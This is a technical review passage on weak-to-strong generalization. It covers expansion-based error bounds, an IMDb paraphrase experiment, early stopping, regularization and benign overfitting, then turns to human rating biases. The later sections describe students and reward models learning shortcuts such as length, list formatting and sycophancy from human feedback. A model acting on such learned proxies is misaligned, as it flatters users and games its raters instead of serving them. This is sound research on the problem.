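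*m* ≥ (1 − α)*d* + *c*α(1 − *d*)

The right-hand side grows with *d*. At *d* = ¼ it equals (1 − α + 3*c*α)/4, the highest misfit that the theorem allows. The student therefore disagrees with at most a quarter of the correct labels, and *k* is at least 3*c*/4. Substituting this bound into the expression for the student's error gives the theorem.

A robust student is thus certain to beat its supervisor on a class if its misfit is below 1.5 × *c*α. The misfit is at least *c*α, because a robust student that fits every correct label must contradict that many wrong ones.

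This bound rises with misfit, whereas the bound in the misfit theorem falls. Expansion guarantees only a certain number of corrections. Any further disagreement with the supervisor could be a new mistake, so it is counted as one in the upper bound.

The constant 3/2 comes from a simplification. Lang and colleagues also prove a tighter version, which they use in their experiments:

student error ≤ (*m* − α(2*c*′ − 1) + 2*c*′αρ) / (1 − 2*c*′α), where *c*′ = *c* / (1 − α + *c*α)

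### When the student's class contains a copy of the supervisor

In the final version of their paper, Lang and colleagues add a proposition that the expansion condition fails if some function in the student's class reproduces all the weak labels. A correctly labelled input and its wrongly labelled neighbour belong to the same true class, so their weak labels differ. Such a function gives them different answers, so it is not robust at the correctly labelled input. The inputs on which it is both right and robust therefore have no wrongly labelled neighbours to expand to.

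Large networks can usually represent such a copy, but the proposition may still not exclude them, because the definition exempts sets no larger than *q*. If almost every correctly labelled input has a wrongly labelled neighbour, the copy is robust almost nowhere, and its set may be small enough to be exempt. The copy itself still fails the theorem's other condition, which limits non-robust inputs, but a robust student from the same class could qualify. When the errors form their own clusters, the proposition holds as stated.

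Enlarging the student's class can improve the bound by lowering the misfit, but it can also weaken the bound by lowering *c*, because more functions then have to expand. Lang and colleagues note that this fits earlier experiments in which richer students did better on some problems and more restricted students did better on others.

### Inputs the supervisor did not label

The second theorem bounds the student's error on the uncovered inputs of a class. It needs expansion from the uncovered inputs in two directions, to the correctly labelled inputs and to the wrongly labelled ones. Let ρ now be the share of uncovered inputs on which the student is not robust. If *m* + ρ is below *c*(1 − *q* − α), then

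error on uncovered inputs ≤ (1 + α / (1 − 2α)) × ρ + max(*q*, (*m* − *c*α) / (*c*(1 − 2α)))

Again the idea is clearest for a fully robust student. Suppose it is wrong on a share *e* of the uncovered inputs. Those inputs have neighbours among at least *c* × *e* of the correctly labelled ones. The student repeats its wrong answer there, which contradicts the labels. The uncovered inputs it gets right have neighbours among at least *c*(1 − *e*) of the wrongly labelled ones, and there its right answer contradicts the labels too. Adding the two gives

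*m* ≥ (1 − α)*ce* + α*c*(1 − *e*)

and solving for *e* gives the second part of the bound. The *q* remains as a minimum because a set of mistakes smaller than *q* need not expand, so the weak labels might not expose it.

If *c* = 1 and *q* = 0, the bound becomes (*m* − α)/(1 − 2α). This is the formula for random label noise, rearranged to give the true error. So fixed errors do no more harm than random ones if each group of similar inputs contains right and wrong labels in the usual proportions.

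Blum and Mitchell described such a case in their 1998 work on co-training, in which two models that see different parts of each input teach each other. Suppose the supervisor uses only one part of the input and the student only the other, and the two parts are independent once we know the true class. Two inputs are neighbours if the student's part is the same in both. The student is then automatically robust, and because the supervisor's errors are unrelated to anything the student can use, *c* is 1 and *q* is 0. Lang and colleagues show that their theorems reduce to Blum and Mitchell's result in this case. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on the same theorems and traces expansion to "overlap" data points, which contain both a simple pattern the supervisor can use and a harder one that only the student can use. The student learns the harder pattern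 from these points and applies it to inputs that lack the simple one.

The second theorem is also relevant to the common practice of keeping only the weak labels that the supervisor is confident about. Stricter filtering lowers α but moves inputs from the covered set to the uncovered one. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) points out that the two sets may then stop resembling each other, and coverage expansion relies on that resemblance. Lang and colleagues don't claim that more coverage is always better or worse. Coverage affects their bounds only through *c* and α, which have to be measured in each case.

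### From perfect to average robustness

Real classifiers are rarely robust in the strict sense. If just one of a review's thousand paraphrases changes the student's answer, the student is not robust at that review. Earlier theories based on expansion, including Wei and colleagues' 2020 theory of self-training (in which a model learns from its own labels), needed strict robustness at most or all inputs. Yet students outperform their supervisors without adversarial training.

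Lang and colleagues therefore call a student η-robust at an input if its answer there differs from its answers on at most a fraction η of the input's neighbours. This condition is much easier to satisfy. If a student's answers on a random input and a random neighbour of that input differ with probability γ, then by Markov's inequality the student fails to be η-robust on at most a fraction γ/η of inputs. For γ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, that is at most 10%.

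In exchange, the data must satisfy a stricter form of expansion. An η-robust student can give different labels to a few neighbouring inputs, so a set can no longer rely on only a few links between neighbours to reach enough of *A*. Lang and colleagues weight each link by the probability of the two inputs it joins. They require the smallest part of *A* that receives at least 1 − η of the weight coming from *U* to be larger than *c* × P(*U* | *B*). Both theorems then hold with η-robustness in place of strict robustness.

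### The film-review experiment

Lang and colleagues applied their "incredible" and "horrible" rule to IMDb, a collection of 25,000 training and 25,000 test reviews, half of them positive. They trained two students on the rule's labels, which cover only 6% of reviews. One student uses word counts, and the other is a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over five training runs for the SentenceBERT student.

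| | Covered negative | Covered positive | Uncovered negative | Uncovered positive | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews | 4 | 2 | 46 | 48 | 100 |
| Rule | 89.5 | 67.1 | – | – | – |
| Word-counting student | 89.5 | 67.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.1 |
| SentenceBERT student | 95.5 | 69.1 | 85.8 | 74.9 | 81.8 |

The word-counting student matched the rule's accuracy exactly on covered reviews and called every other review negative. The same kind of student reached 84.9% when trained on correct labels, not far behind SentenceBERT's 89.4%, so it had the capacity for the task. For this student, a review and its paraphrase are far apart if only one contains "incredible", so nothing keeps it from giving them different labels.

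To measure expansion for the SentenceBERT student, Lang and colleagues needed neighbours, which they defined as paraphrases and generated in two steps. For example, one review calls watching a film "an incredible burden", and the rule marks it as positive because it contains "incredible". The first step produces a version with neither "incredible" nor "horrible", which calls watching the film "a burden". GPT-4 then adds "horrible", making it "a horrible burden". The meaning hasn't changed, but the rule now gives the correct label. The next table gives the results on covered reviews. The misfit and the student's error are the worst values from the five runs, and both bounds leave out the robustness term.

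| True class | Supervisor error (α) | Expansion (*c*) | Misfit (*m*) | Simple bound | Tighter bound | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.11 | 0.848 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.33 | 0.497 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

For negative reviews, the simple formula gives 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.272) = 0.09, which is below the supervisor's error of 0.11. The tighter version gives 0.05. Both predict a gain, and the student made fewer errors than the rule. For positive reviews, the simple formula gives 0.29 + 0.33 × (1 − 0.7455) = 0.37, which is above the supervisor's 0.33, so the theory does not guarantee a gain. In the worst run, the student did slightly worse than the rule.

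The identity from the proof gives only a rough idea of what happened on individual reviews, because the worst misfit and the worst error may come from different runs. On negative reviews, the student corrected about 86% of the wrong labels and departed from about 3% of the right ones. On positive reviews, it corrected about 41% of the wrong labels but departed from about 23% of the right ones, which cancelled the benefit. Both correction rates are slightly above the minimum, *c*(1 − *d*), that expansion implies for a robust student.

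The contrast between the classes is less sharp than it looks in the second table. Over the five runs, the student was on average 2 points more accurate than the rule on covered positive reviews, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. An average accuracy of 95.5% on negative reviews implies a worst error of at least 0.045, which doesn't quite match the published 0.04. An error of that size would put the outcome very close to the tighter bound.

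On uncovered reviews, Lang and colleagues used a version of the second theorem with a separate expansion constant for each direction:

| True class | Expansion to correct labels | Expansion to wrong labels | Bound | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Positive | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Both bounds are better than guessing, even though the rule labels only one review in 17. Wei and colleagues' theorem would not apply, because adapting it to partial labels requires the rule to cover at least two thirds of inputs.

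The bound for negative reviews, however, is sensitive to small changes in the inputs, because with so little expansion to correct labels the formula divides by a number close to zero. With the rounded figures, increasing the misfit from 0.12 to 0.13 raises the bound from about 0.35 to about 0.64. The second direction of expansion is also essential. Lang and colleagues' weaker theorem, which uses only expansion to correct labels, would give bounds of about 0.84 and 0.58 with these numbers.

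*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) later computed the first bound for a network that learned to outline cell nuclei in brain images from automatically generated labels. The bound was 0.32 and the observed error was 0.17. The paper calls these reasonably close, but the bound is almost twice the error, so the result supports the theory only in the sense that the error did not exceed the bound.

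### What the measurements leave open

The constant *c* is a minimum over all the sets that the student's class can generate. Checking expansion exactly for every subset is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast enough for large datasets. Nobody knows whether the check becomes efficient when restricted to the sets a student can generate, and Lang and colleagues describe the minimization they would need as intractable. They instead trained the student five times on random samples of 80% of the covered reviews, measured expansion for each resulting classifier, and took the lowest value. A function that none of the five runs produced might expand less, so the true *c* could be smaller. But this shortcut checks only functions that training reaches, which are arguably the ones that matter for a large network.

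Generating only one neighbour for each review, although a review has many, has the opposite effect and can only understate expansion. Lang and colleagues also prove that expansion in a sample can't exceed the true value by much more than √(*V*/*n*), where *V* measures the complexity of the student's class and *n* is the number of sampled inputs from the set being reached. That margin is far too wide to be useful here, because the set of 25,000 reviews contains only about 110 wrongly labelled negative reviews and 165 positive ones, while SentenceBERT's representation has several hundred dimensions.

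The omitted robustness term could also raise the bounds. If the student were non-robust on 10% of covered reviews, the tighter bound would rise from 0.05 to about 0.07 for negative reviews and from 0.37 to about 0.44 for positive ones. The bound would still predict a gain on negative reviews until the non-robust share reached about a quarter. But Lang and colleagues measured ordinary expansion, which is paired with strict robustness, and did nothing to make their student strictly robust. The computed values are therefore only estimates of the bounds and don't guarantee anything about this student.

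The procedure also needs true labels, both to sort the covered reviews into correctly and wrongly labelled ones and to calculate α. The paraphrases depend on them indirectly, because Lang and colleagues used a classifier trained on true labels to discard rewrites that changed a review's sentiment. They present the procedure as a test of their assumptions, and someone who has only weak labels could not use it as a warning.

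Its results favor Lang and colleagues' theorem over Wei and colleagues' older one. The older theorem uses expansion in the opposite direction, from the student's mistakes on wrongly labelled inputs to correctly labelled ones, and requires *c* to be above α/(1 − α). For positive reviews that threshold is 0.49, and the measured value was 0.32, so the older theorem doesn't apply. Lang and colleagues' theorem only requires *c* to be above zero. Still, its simple version barely covers the positive reviews, because their misfit of 0.29 is almost exactly at the permitted maximum, which leaves no room for non-robust inputs.

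### Errors that have no correctly labelled neighbours

The film-review rule's errors are easy to expose, because changing one word changes the weak label without changing the meaning. Other errors cover a whole region. Suppose a supervisor approves every answer above a certain length, and every paraphrase of a long answer is also long. Then all the long bad answers are wrongly labelled, and their only neighbours are other long bad answers. The correctly labelled bad answers have no neighbours among them, so *c* is 0.

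Lang and colleagues don't discuss this case, but the consequence follows from their theorem. At *c* = 0, both the simple and the tighter bound for a robust student reduce to *m* + α, which is the triangle inequality. The student can copy all the errors in the region without making further mistakes and remain perfectly robust, because it never has to treat two neighbours differently. A human rater's preference for long answers could be an error of this kind.

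The guarantee is only a little better if some inputs in the wrongly labelled region have correctly labelled neighbours. If 10% of the wrongly labelled inputs do, *c* can be at most 0.1, because even the full set of correctly labelled inputs neighbours only that 10%. With α = 0.3, the tighter bound can then guarantee an error of 0.27 at best.

An upper bound limits only how bad the student can be, so none of this proves that the student will fail. Suppose α is 0.3 and *c* is 0. A perfect copy of the supervisor has a misfit of 0 and an error of 0.3, which equals its bound. A student that answers everything correctly has a misfit of 0.3 and an error of 0, but its bound is 0.6. The better student therefore has the worse bound. A pretrained student might well ignore the length rule because it already represents the quality of an answer in some other way, and an analysis based on neighbours would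 not account for that.

The result also depends on what counts as a neighbour. If a summary of a long answer were its neighbour, the region would no longer be closed, and *c* could be well above zero. But to be robust, the student would then have to give the same verdict on an answer and its summary, and a student that has learned to reward length does not. It would be non-robust on much of the region, so the bound would be loose because of ρ instead of *c*. Wider neighbourhoods help only if the student already tends to ignore the difference between neighbours.

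## Simple errors are learned first: data, training time and regularization

A large network can usually represent its supervisor's errors, and it can learn an error that covers a whole region of inputs without treating any two neighbours differently. Burns and colleagues argue that with unlimited weak labels, unlimited training steps and no regularization, such a student should become a copy of its supervisor, with a PGR of zero. But real training uses a limited number of examples and steps, and it often includes a penalty on large weights. When it ends, the student has learned some patterns in the weak labels almost completely and others hardly at all. On this account, an error is learnable if the student learns it before training stops.

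### How fast a student learns each part of the labels

The mechanism is easiest to see in linear regression. Suppose the student's features *x*₁, *x*₂, … are uncorrelated, and feature *x*ᵢ has an average square of λᵢ, its eigenvalue. The supervisor answers Σ *g*ᵢ*x*ᵢ and the student answers Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. With unlimited data, half the average squared difference between them is

½ Σ λᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ)²

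One gradient step with learning rate η changes each weight *w*ᵢ by −ηλᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ). If *r* stands for ηλᵢ, every step multiplies the remaining difference on that feature by 1 − *r*. A student that starts with all its weights at zero has therefore, after *t* steps, learned this share of the supervisor's weight:

1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

According to the formula, the student first learns whatever lies along features that vary a lot in its own representation, whether or not the supervisor's weights on those features are correct. "Simple" here means lying along such features.

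The following example uses invented numbers. The correct answer has a mean square of 1 and depends on one feature, with *r* = 0.1. The supervisor's error depends on another feature and has a mean square of 0.25. The table compares an error that is learned slowly (*r* = 0.001) with one that is learned quickly (*r* = 0.1).

| Steps | Truth learned | Slow error learned | Student error if the supervisor's error is slow | Student error if it is fast |
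|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 15 | 79.4% | 1.5% | 0.042 | 0.200 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 4.9% | 0.001 | 0.247 |
| 500 | 100% | 39.4% | 0.039 | 0.250 |
| 5,000 | 100% | 99.3% | 0.247 | 0.250 |

If the error is slow to learn, a student that stops after 50 steps has learned almost all of the truth and little of the error. By 5,000 steps it is nearly a copy of its supervisor. If the error is fast to learn, the student has learned 99.5% of both the error and the truth after 50 steps, and no stopping time separates the two. Stopping at about 15 steps still makes the student slightly better than its supervisor, but only because all its answers are about a fifth too small, which happens to remove more error than truth.

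A penalty on large weights produces the same order. If ½κ Σ *w*ᵢ² is added to the loss, the student learns only a share λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of the supervisor's weight on each feature, however long it trains. With κ = 0.01, that share is 91% for a feature with eigenvalue λᵢ = 0.1 and 9% for one with λᵢ = 0.001.

### Random features and the window for stopping

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this mechanism can produce a gain without any pretraining. The supervisor and student are both two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the second. The supervisor is narrow and perfectly trained on correct answers, so all its errors come from having too few random features. The student is much wider. It replicates the supervisor's mistakes if it trains to the end, but can do much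 better if it stops early. Even then, for a target with a mean square of 1, the student's error can't fall below roughly the square of the supervisor's, so if the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's is about 0.01 at best.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes an infinitely wide student at every stopping time. The student again learns each component at its own rate, and with continuous training the share learned by time *t* becomes 1 − e^(−λ*t*). The inputs are random points on a sphere in *d* dimensions, and the components are spherical harmonics, which are polynomials sorted by degree. Learning a component of degree *k* takes time of order *d*^(*k*+1). In 100 dimensions, a component of degree 4 therefore takes on the order of 10,000 times as long as one of degree 2.

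A supervisor with *d*^α neurons can represent components of degree below α, and its errors lie mostly near that limit. If the target has a lower degree, the student learns the target long before it learns the errors. With *d*³ neurons and a target of degree 2, for example, the supervisor's error shrinks like 1/*d* as *d* grows, while the error of a student that stops training at the right time shrinks like 1/*d*². The right time is after the student has learned the target but before it has copied the supervisor's errors.

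The window narrows when the student learns part of the target quickly and part of it slowly. Oliveira and Paquette give an example with *d*⁵ neurons, in which the target is almost entirely of degree 2 but has a tiny component of degree 4. By the time the student has learned the tiny component, it has also begun to copy the supervisor's degree-4 errors. The best student's error is then of order *d*⁻⁵, which is much lower than the supervisor's *d*⁻³ but higher than the *d*⁻⁶ that the general limit would allow.

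In another example, the supervisor has only *d*³ neurons and cannot represent the degree-4 component. The student then improves on the supervisor by no more than a constant factor, whenever training stops. It starts with zero weights, so all its information about the target comes from the supervisor's labels.

These results rest on approximate formulas for the errors, which closely match simulations, but Oliveira and Paquette have not proved them exact for these networks. The bigger limitation for the question of simple errors is that the supervisor is a perfectly trained narrow network, which makes its mistakes mainly on complicated components, so the theory describes a favorable case. The learning formula implies that if a supervisor made a degree-2 error, the student would learn it at the same time as a correct degree-2 component.

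*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) extends the random-feature analysis to students trained with a penalty on large weights. It finds that such a student's error can shrink faster than its supervisor's as data and model size grow.

### What a penalty can and cannot correct

In the illustration, the student made a small gain even on a fast error, because stopping early shrank all its answers. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyzes this kind of gain in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of squared weights. The supervisor trains on noisy labels, and the student trains on the supervisor's answers to fresh inputs. All features have the same variance, so no error is faster to learn than another.

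Moniri and Hassani prove that a student can beat its supervisor only if the supervisor's regularization penalty was smaller than the best one, which equals the variance of the label noise times the ratio of features to labels. With 500 features, 2,000 labels and a noise variance of 1, the best penalty is 0.25. A supervisor with a smaller penalty fits too much of the noise in its labels, and the student's penalty makes up for this. Any sufficiently small student penalty works if the student has more weak labels than features. With fewer labels than features, the student's penalty must fall within a certain range, and in some cases no penalty works.

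With very many weak labels, a student with penalty λ divides each of the supervisor's weights by 1 + λ. This shrinks the correct part of each weight and the error in it by the same factor, which helps only if the supervisor's weights were too large. If the supervisor was already trained with the best penalty, the student cannot improve on it, even if errors remain.

That changes if pretraining has given the student better features. In a second model, Moniri and Hassani let the student use one direction with almost no penalty and vary how closely that direction matches the target. When the match is poor, the student never beats a supervisor trained with the best penalty. When the match is close, it does so over a range of penalties. In terms of the illustration, pretraining has raised the *r* of the truth without raising the *r* of most errors. The same algebra suggests that pretraining could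 also reduce the penalty for learning the supervisor's mistakes, if they happened to lie along the favored direction.

Moniri and Hassani's third model lets the features change during training. The correct answer is the sum of an easy function and a hard function, each depending on one direction in the input. The easy function is linearly correlated with its direction, so a single gradient step can find it. The hard function, such as *z*² − 1, has no linear correlation with its direction, so a single step misses it. They compare the easy part to the vocabulary of an unfamiliar language and the hard part to logical reasoning, which a model can acquire from many other tasks.

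The supervisor starts from random weights, takes one step on correct labels and learns only the easy direction. The student has already learned the hard direction in pretraining, so unlike the random-feature student, it has information that is absent from the weak labels. After one step on the supervisor's labels, its weights align with both directions. The theorem proves this alignment but not a lower test error. Moniri and Hassani also warn that too much training on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget the hard direction. The student can then end up missing the same direction as its supervisor, even if it never learns a specific mistake.

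### Fitting every label without copying every error

Early stopping isn't always necessary. As in Xue and colleagues' toy example, a student can fit the wrong labels in training and still do well on new inputs, which statisticians call benign overfitting. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that benign overfitting can produce a gain even when the student's features would let it copy the supervisor exactly.

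The supervisor and student are both linear classifiers, and each fits all its training labels with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. A few directions in the features have high variance, and the true label depends on one of them. These directions stand out more in the student's features than in the supervisor's. The supervisor trains on so few correct labels that its accuracy approaches 50%, no better than guessing. Even so, the student's accuracy jumps from near 50% to near 100% as the number of weak labels grows.

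Each weak label carries only a little information about the true label, but that information always lies in the same direction, which is easy for the student to use. The supervisor's errors are spread across very many other directions, so fitting them in training has little effect on the student's predictions for new inputs. In some regimes, the student would have failed if it had trained on the supervisor's small set of correct labels instead.

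This is consistent with the argument about unlimited data, because the weak labels in the theorem become more numerous but remain far fewer than the student's features. If the number of features stayed fixed and the weak labels increased without limit, the supervisor's rule would be the only linear classifier that fitted them all. The result also depends on how the errors are spread. The theorem would not cover a supervisor with a consistent bias along one of the high-variance directions, and the student would learn that bias as readily as the truth.

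*From Linear to Nonlinear* follows the training of a nonlinear network step by step. Each input has three patches, two with signals and one with noise. An easy signal always has the same sign for a given class. A hard signal can have either sign, so a linear supervisor can't use it and does no better than chance on inputs with only hard signals. The student, a two-layer network, can detect each sign separately and can learn the hard signals from correctly labelled overlap points, which contain both kinds of signal.

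In the simulation, 40% of inputs had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. The supervisor was 85.1% accurate, as one would expect from a model that guesses on 30% of inputs. Among the inputs with a hard signal, about three quarters therefore had the correct label. The outcome depended on the number of weak labels:

- With 75 weak labels, the student memorized the noise in each example. It fitted every label but was only about as accurate as its supervisor on new inputs.
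- With 2,000, it also fitted every label, but it had seen the hard signals often enough to beat its supervisor.
- With 20,000, it learned the signals before it memorized the noise. Its test accuracy came close to 100% while it still disagreed with the wrong labels, and then fell as training continued.

The researchers proved the first two outcomes and the early success in the third. They observed the later decline but did not prove it. Their explanation is that once the student fits the correct labels well, those examples hardly affect its weights, so the wrong labels produce most of the updates and gradually undo what the student has learned about the hard signals.

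They found a similar rise and fall on real images, which were pairs of handwritten digits, partly darkened and surrounded with noise. With 500 weak labels, the student was 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor. It was 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 labels, but only 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The accuracies varied by up to 4 points between runs, so the decline is only suggestive. In all these cases, the supervisor's wrong labels were on inputs where it was guessing. A supervisor that followed a rule such as "longer is better" would make consistent errors that the student could learn, and the theorems don't cover that case.

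### Rising and falling accuracy in language models

Burns and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2023 when they tracked students' true accuracy during training. Accuracy usually rose throughout when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, but when the gap was large, it often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The student had seen each example at most once by then, so the decline can't come from memorizing repeated examples. Burns and colleagues interpret it as overfitting to the supervisor's errors.

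Stopping training when accuracy against the correct answers was highest raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the reward modeling data and about 15 points on the language tasks, compared with the end of training. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be partly luck.

Finding the best stopping time requires the correct answers, which aren't available in practice. On the language tasks, choosing when to stop by agreement with the weak labels gave a PGR about 10 points lower. The linear illustration suggests this is because agreement with the supervisor keeps rising as the student learns the supervisor's errors, so it doesn't peak when true accuracy does.

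The problem shrank when training included a confidence loss, an extra term that rewards confident predictions even when they contradict the weak labels. For large gaps on the language tasks, the benefit of stopping at the true optimum fell from about 15 points to about 5. This fits the view that the student starts out closer to the truth and drifts towards its supervisor. But accuracy would also rise and then fall if the student were forgetting useful features from pretraining, as Moniri and Hassani's model allows, so the accuracy curves alone can't show whether it was learning specific errors.

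### How many labels an error takes to learn

Bayesian reasoning gives another way to compare simple and complicated errors. Suppose a student model has two possible explanations for its supervisor's labels. The first is that the labels are correct except for random errors in 30% of cases. The second is that they follow the supervisor's exact rule, which predicts every label. The second explanation takes *K* more bits to describe, so its prior probability is 2^*K* times lower.

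The copy gives every label a probability of 1. The explanation with slips gives a probability of 0.7 to a correct label and 0.3 to a wrong one. On average, each label therefore shifts the evidence towards the copy by

0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 0.88 bits

and the copy becomes the more probable explanation after about *K*/0.88 labels. If *K* is 20, which makes the copy about a million times less probable at the start, that takes only 23 labels. If *K* is 1,000, it takes about 1,135, and if *K* is a million, more than a million. A preference for long answers might cost a few dozen bits, whereas the detailed errors of a small neural network could cost vastly more. The cost also depends on what the student already knows. Pretraining on large amounts of the supervisor's own output would make the copy cheaper.

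Enough data eventually outweighs any finite penalty on copying the supervisor, so the student is completely protected only if its hypotheses don't include a copy of the supervisor. That can happen even if the student has every hypothesis its supervisor has. For example, a supervisor might think a coin lands either always heads or always tails, give each a probability of one half, and draw a fresh label from this mixture for every toss. The labels would look like fair coin flips, which a student with only the same two hypotheses can't explain. To imitate the supervisor, the student would also need a hypothesis for the mixture.

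The example depends on drawing each label separately. A supervisor that really held one of those two beliefs would label every toss the same way. A frozen classifier that always gives its most probable answer follows one fixed rule, and a student can copy that rule if it is among the student's hypotheses.

A much stronger student will have more hypotheses, probably including one for the mixture. This raises the worry that weak-to-strong generalization will break down when a very strong student learns from a very weak supervisor. Experiments by Burns and colleagues give mixed evidence. For a given supervisor, PGR tended to rise with the student's size on the language tasks but fell on chess puzzles. Neither trend shows what would happen with far more weak labels or a much wider gap.

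One possible remedy is for the student to update less on each weak label. Giving every label a tenth of its usual weight only delays the copying of the supervisor's errors, because the student then needs ten times as many labels to learn them. Preventing it permanently requires weights that shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite. If they add up to at most 100 full labels, the evidence for copying can't exceed about 88 bits on average, so the student never learns an error that takes 1,000 bits to describe. It can still learn one that takes 50 bits, and the same limit restricts how much it can learn about the truth.

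## The case that human errors are the worst kind

The three accounts describe which errors a student learns. What they predict for human supervision depends on the errors people make. The argument that human errors are the worst kind rests on four premises:

1. Many human errors depend on a few simple features of an answer, such as its length, fluency, confident tone or flattery.
2. People make these errors consistently, so collecting more labels does not average them out.
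3. Different people share them, so hiring more annotators does not average them out either.
4. Models pretrained on human text already represent what people would say, including where people would be wrong.

If the premises hold, all three accounts predict that the student will copy the errors. In the misfit account, the errors lie inside the student's space, because a strong model's features almost certainly include length and tone. In the neighbour account, the errors have few or no correctly labelled neighbours, as in the earlier example of long answers. In the account based on training time, the student learns the errors early. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) makes this last point about sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. It says training readily finds sycophancy because agreeing with the user is a simple rule that accounts for much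 of the feedback. The paper uses this explanation to motivate a new training method, and its experiments test only the method.

### Measured biases in human ratings

The best evidence on the first two premises comes from preference data, in which people compare two answers and choose one. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 such votes on chatbots that search the web and cite sources. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which converts differences between two answers into the odds that a user prefers one of them. The coefficient for length was 0.334, so an answer one unit longer on the study's normalized scale beats an otherwise equal answer about 58% of the time. The coefficient was only 0.156 when users wanted to look up a fact.

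A preference for longer answers may not be a mistake, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. Citations are a clearer case. For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check whether each cited page supported its claim. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so users favored answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones. These are correlations, so the answers with irrelevant citations may have had other qualities users liked.

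*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how document length affects expert judgment. The researchers asked 51 practicing lawyers to judge legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The better documents were usually longer, so for 300 comparisons the researchers generated a new version of the weaker document that was longer than the better one, and asked returning lawyers to judge the pair. Assuming that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' original preference for the better document, measured above chance, was associated with length. Because that share is more than half, the estimate implies that the lawyers chose the weaker document more often than not once it was longer. Yang and colleagues caution that the preference for longer documents may not all be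 bias, because careful legal work often takes more words.

These biases are measurable, but they explain only a small part of what people choose. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a test in which a language model applied the rule "prefer the longer answer" to two collections of human choices. The rule matched 57.1% of the choices in one and 57.7% in the other, compared with about 50% for guessing. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), the identity of the model and the position of its answer explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding seven features of the text raised that to 22.6%. The 19.5% may already include some of the effect of length, since some models write longer answers than others. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that length, sentiment and politeness each have only limited influence on people's choices.

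So the first premise is true of some human errors but probably not of most. The biases can still do harm, because a student with enough ratings can learn a small bonus for length just as well as a large one, although a small bonus does less damage.

A student can even learn a bias that people don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several reward models. When only one answer used list-style formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, including length, flattery and vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. On these pairs, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with a reward model's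 choices (+0.36).

People apparently didn't like most of these features for their own sake. Most likely, the features often appeared in the original data alongside qualities that people did like, and the reward models learned the features as a shortcut. This weakens the first premise as a description of people but supports the claim that a model trained on human ratings tends to pick up simple rules.

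### Why more annotators may not help

Suppose five graders each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 20% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three of them are wrong is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 5.8%. If they all share one bias and are wrong on the same 20% of questions, they always vote together, so the majority is also wrong 20% of the time.

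Real graders probably fall in between. The middle row of the table assumes that all the graders share a bias that makes them wrong on 10% of questions, and each also makes independent mistakes on one in nine of the others, so each grader's total error rate is still 20%.

| Source of errors | One grader | Majority of five | Majority of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 20% | 5.8% | 0% |
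| Half shared bias, half slips | 20% | 11.0% | 10% |
| Shared bias | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, the shared bias causes half of a single grader's errors but about nine tenths of the errors that remain after five graders vote. Voting removes the slips, which a student trained on many separate labels would average out anyway, and leaves the errors the student can learn.

The lawyers in JudgmentBench seem to have made errors of both kinds. A single lawyer preferred the better document 66.9% of the time and agreed with the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. But when Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgments on each task, from about 17 lawyers on average, the rankings had a mean correlation of 0.908 with the intended order. Much of the individual lawyers' error was therefore irregular and averaged out. We can't tell from the pooled rankings whether the lawyers shared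 a preference for quality or for length, because the intended order largely followed length.

How widely people share a bias also depends on the bias and on who is rating. In *SciArena* (2025), where users compare answers based on scientific literature, users clearly preferred citations that supported the claim, unlike users of Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that human judges of research answers preferred fewer citations and penalized mismatches between in-text citations and the reference list, but length still had a large effect on their choices. Using more careful or expert annotators may therefore remove some shared biases but not others. *compar:IA* (2026), on a French government platform for comparing chatbots, notes that many such biases reflect how people judge and are therefore hard to eliminate during data collection.

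### The human simulator

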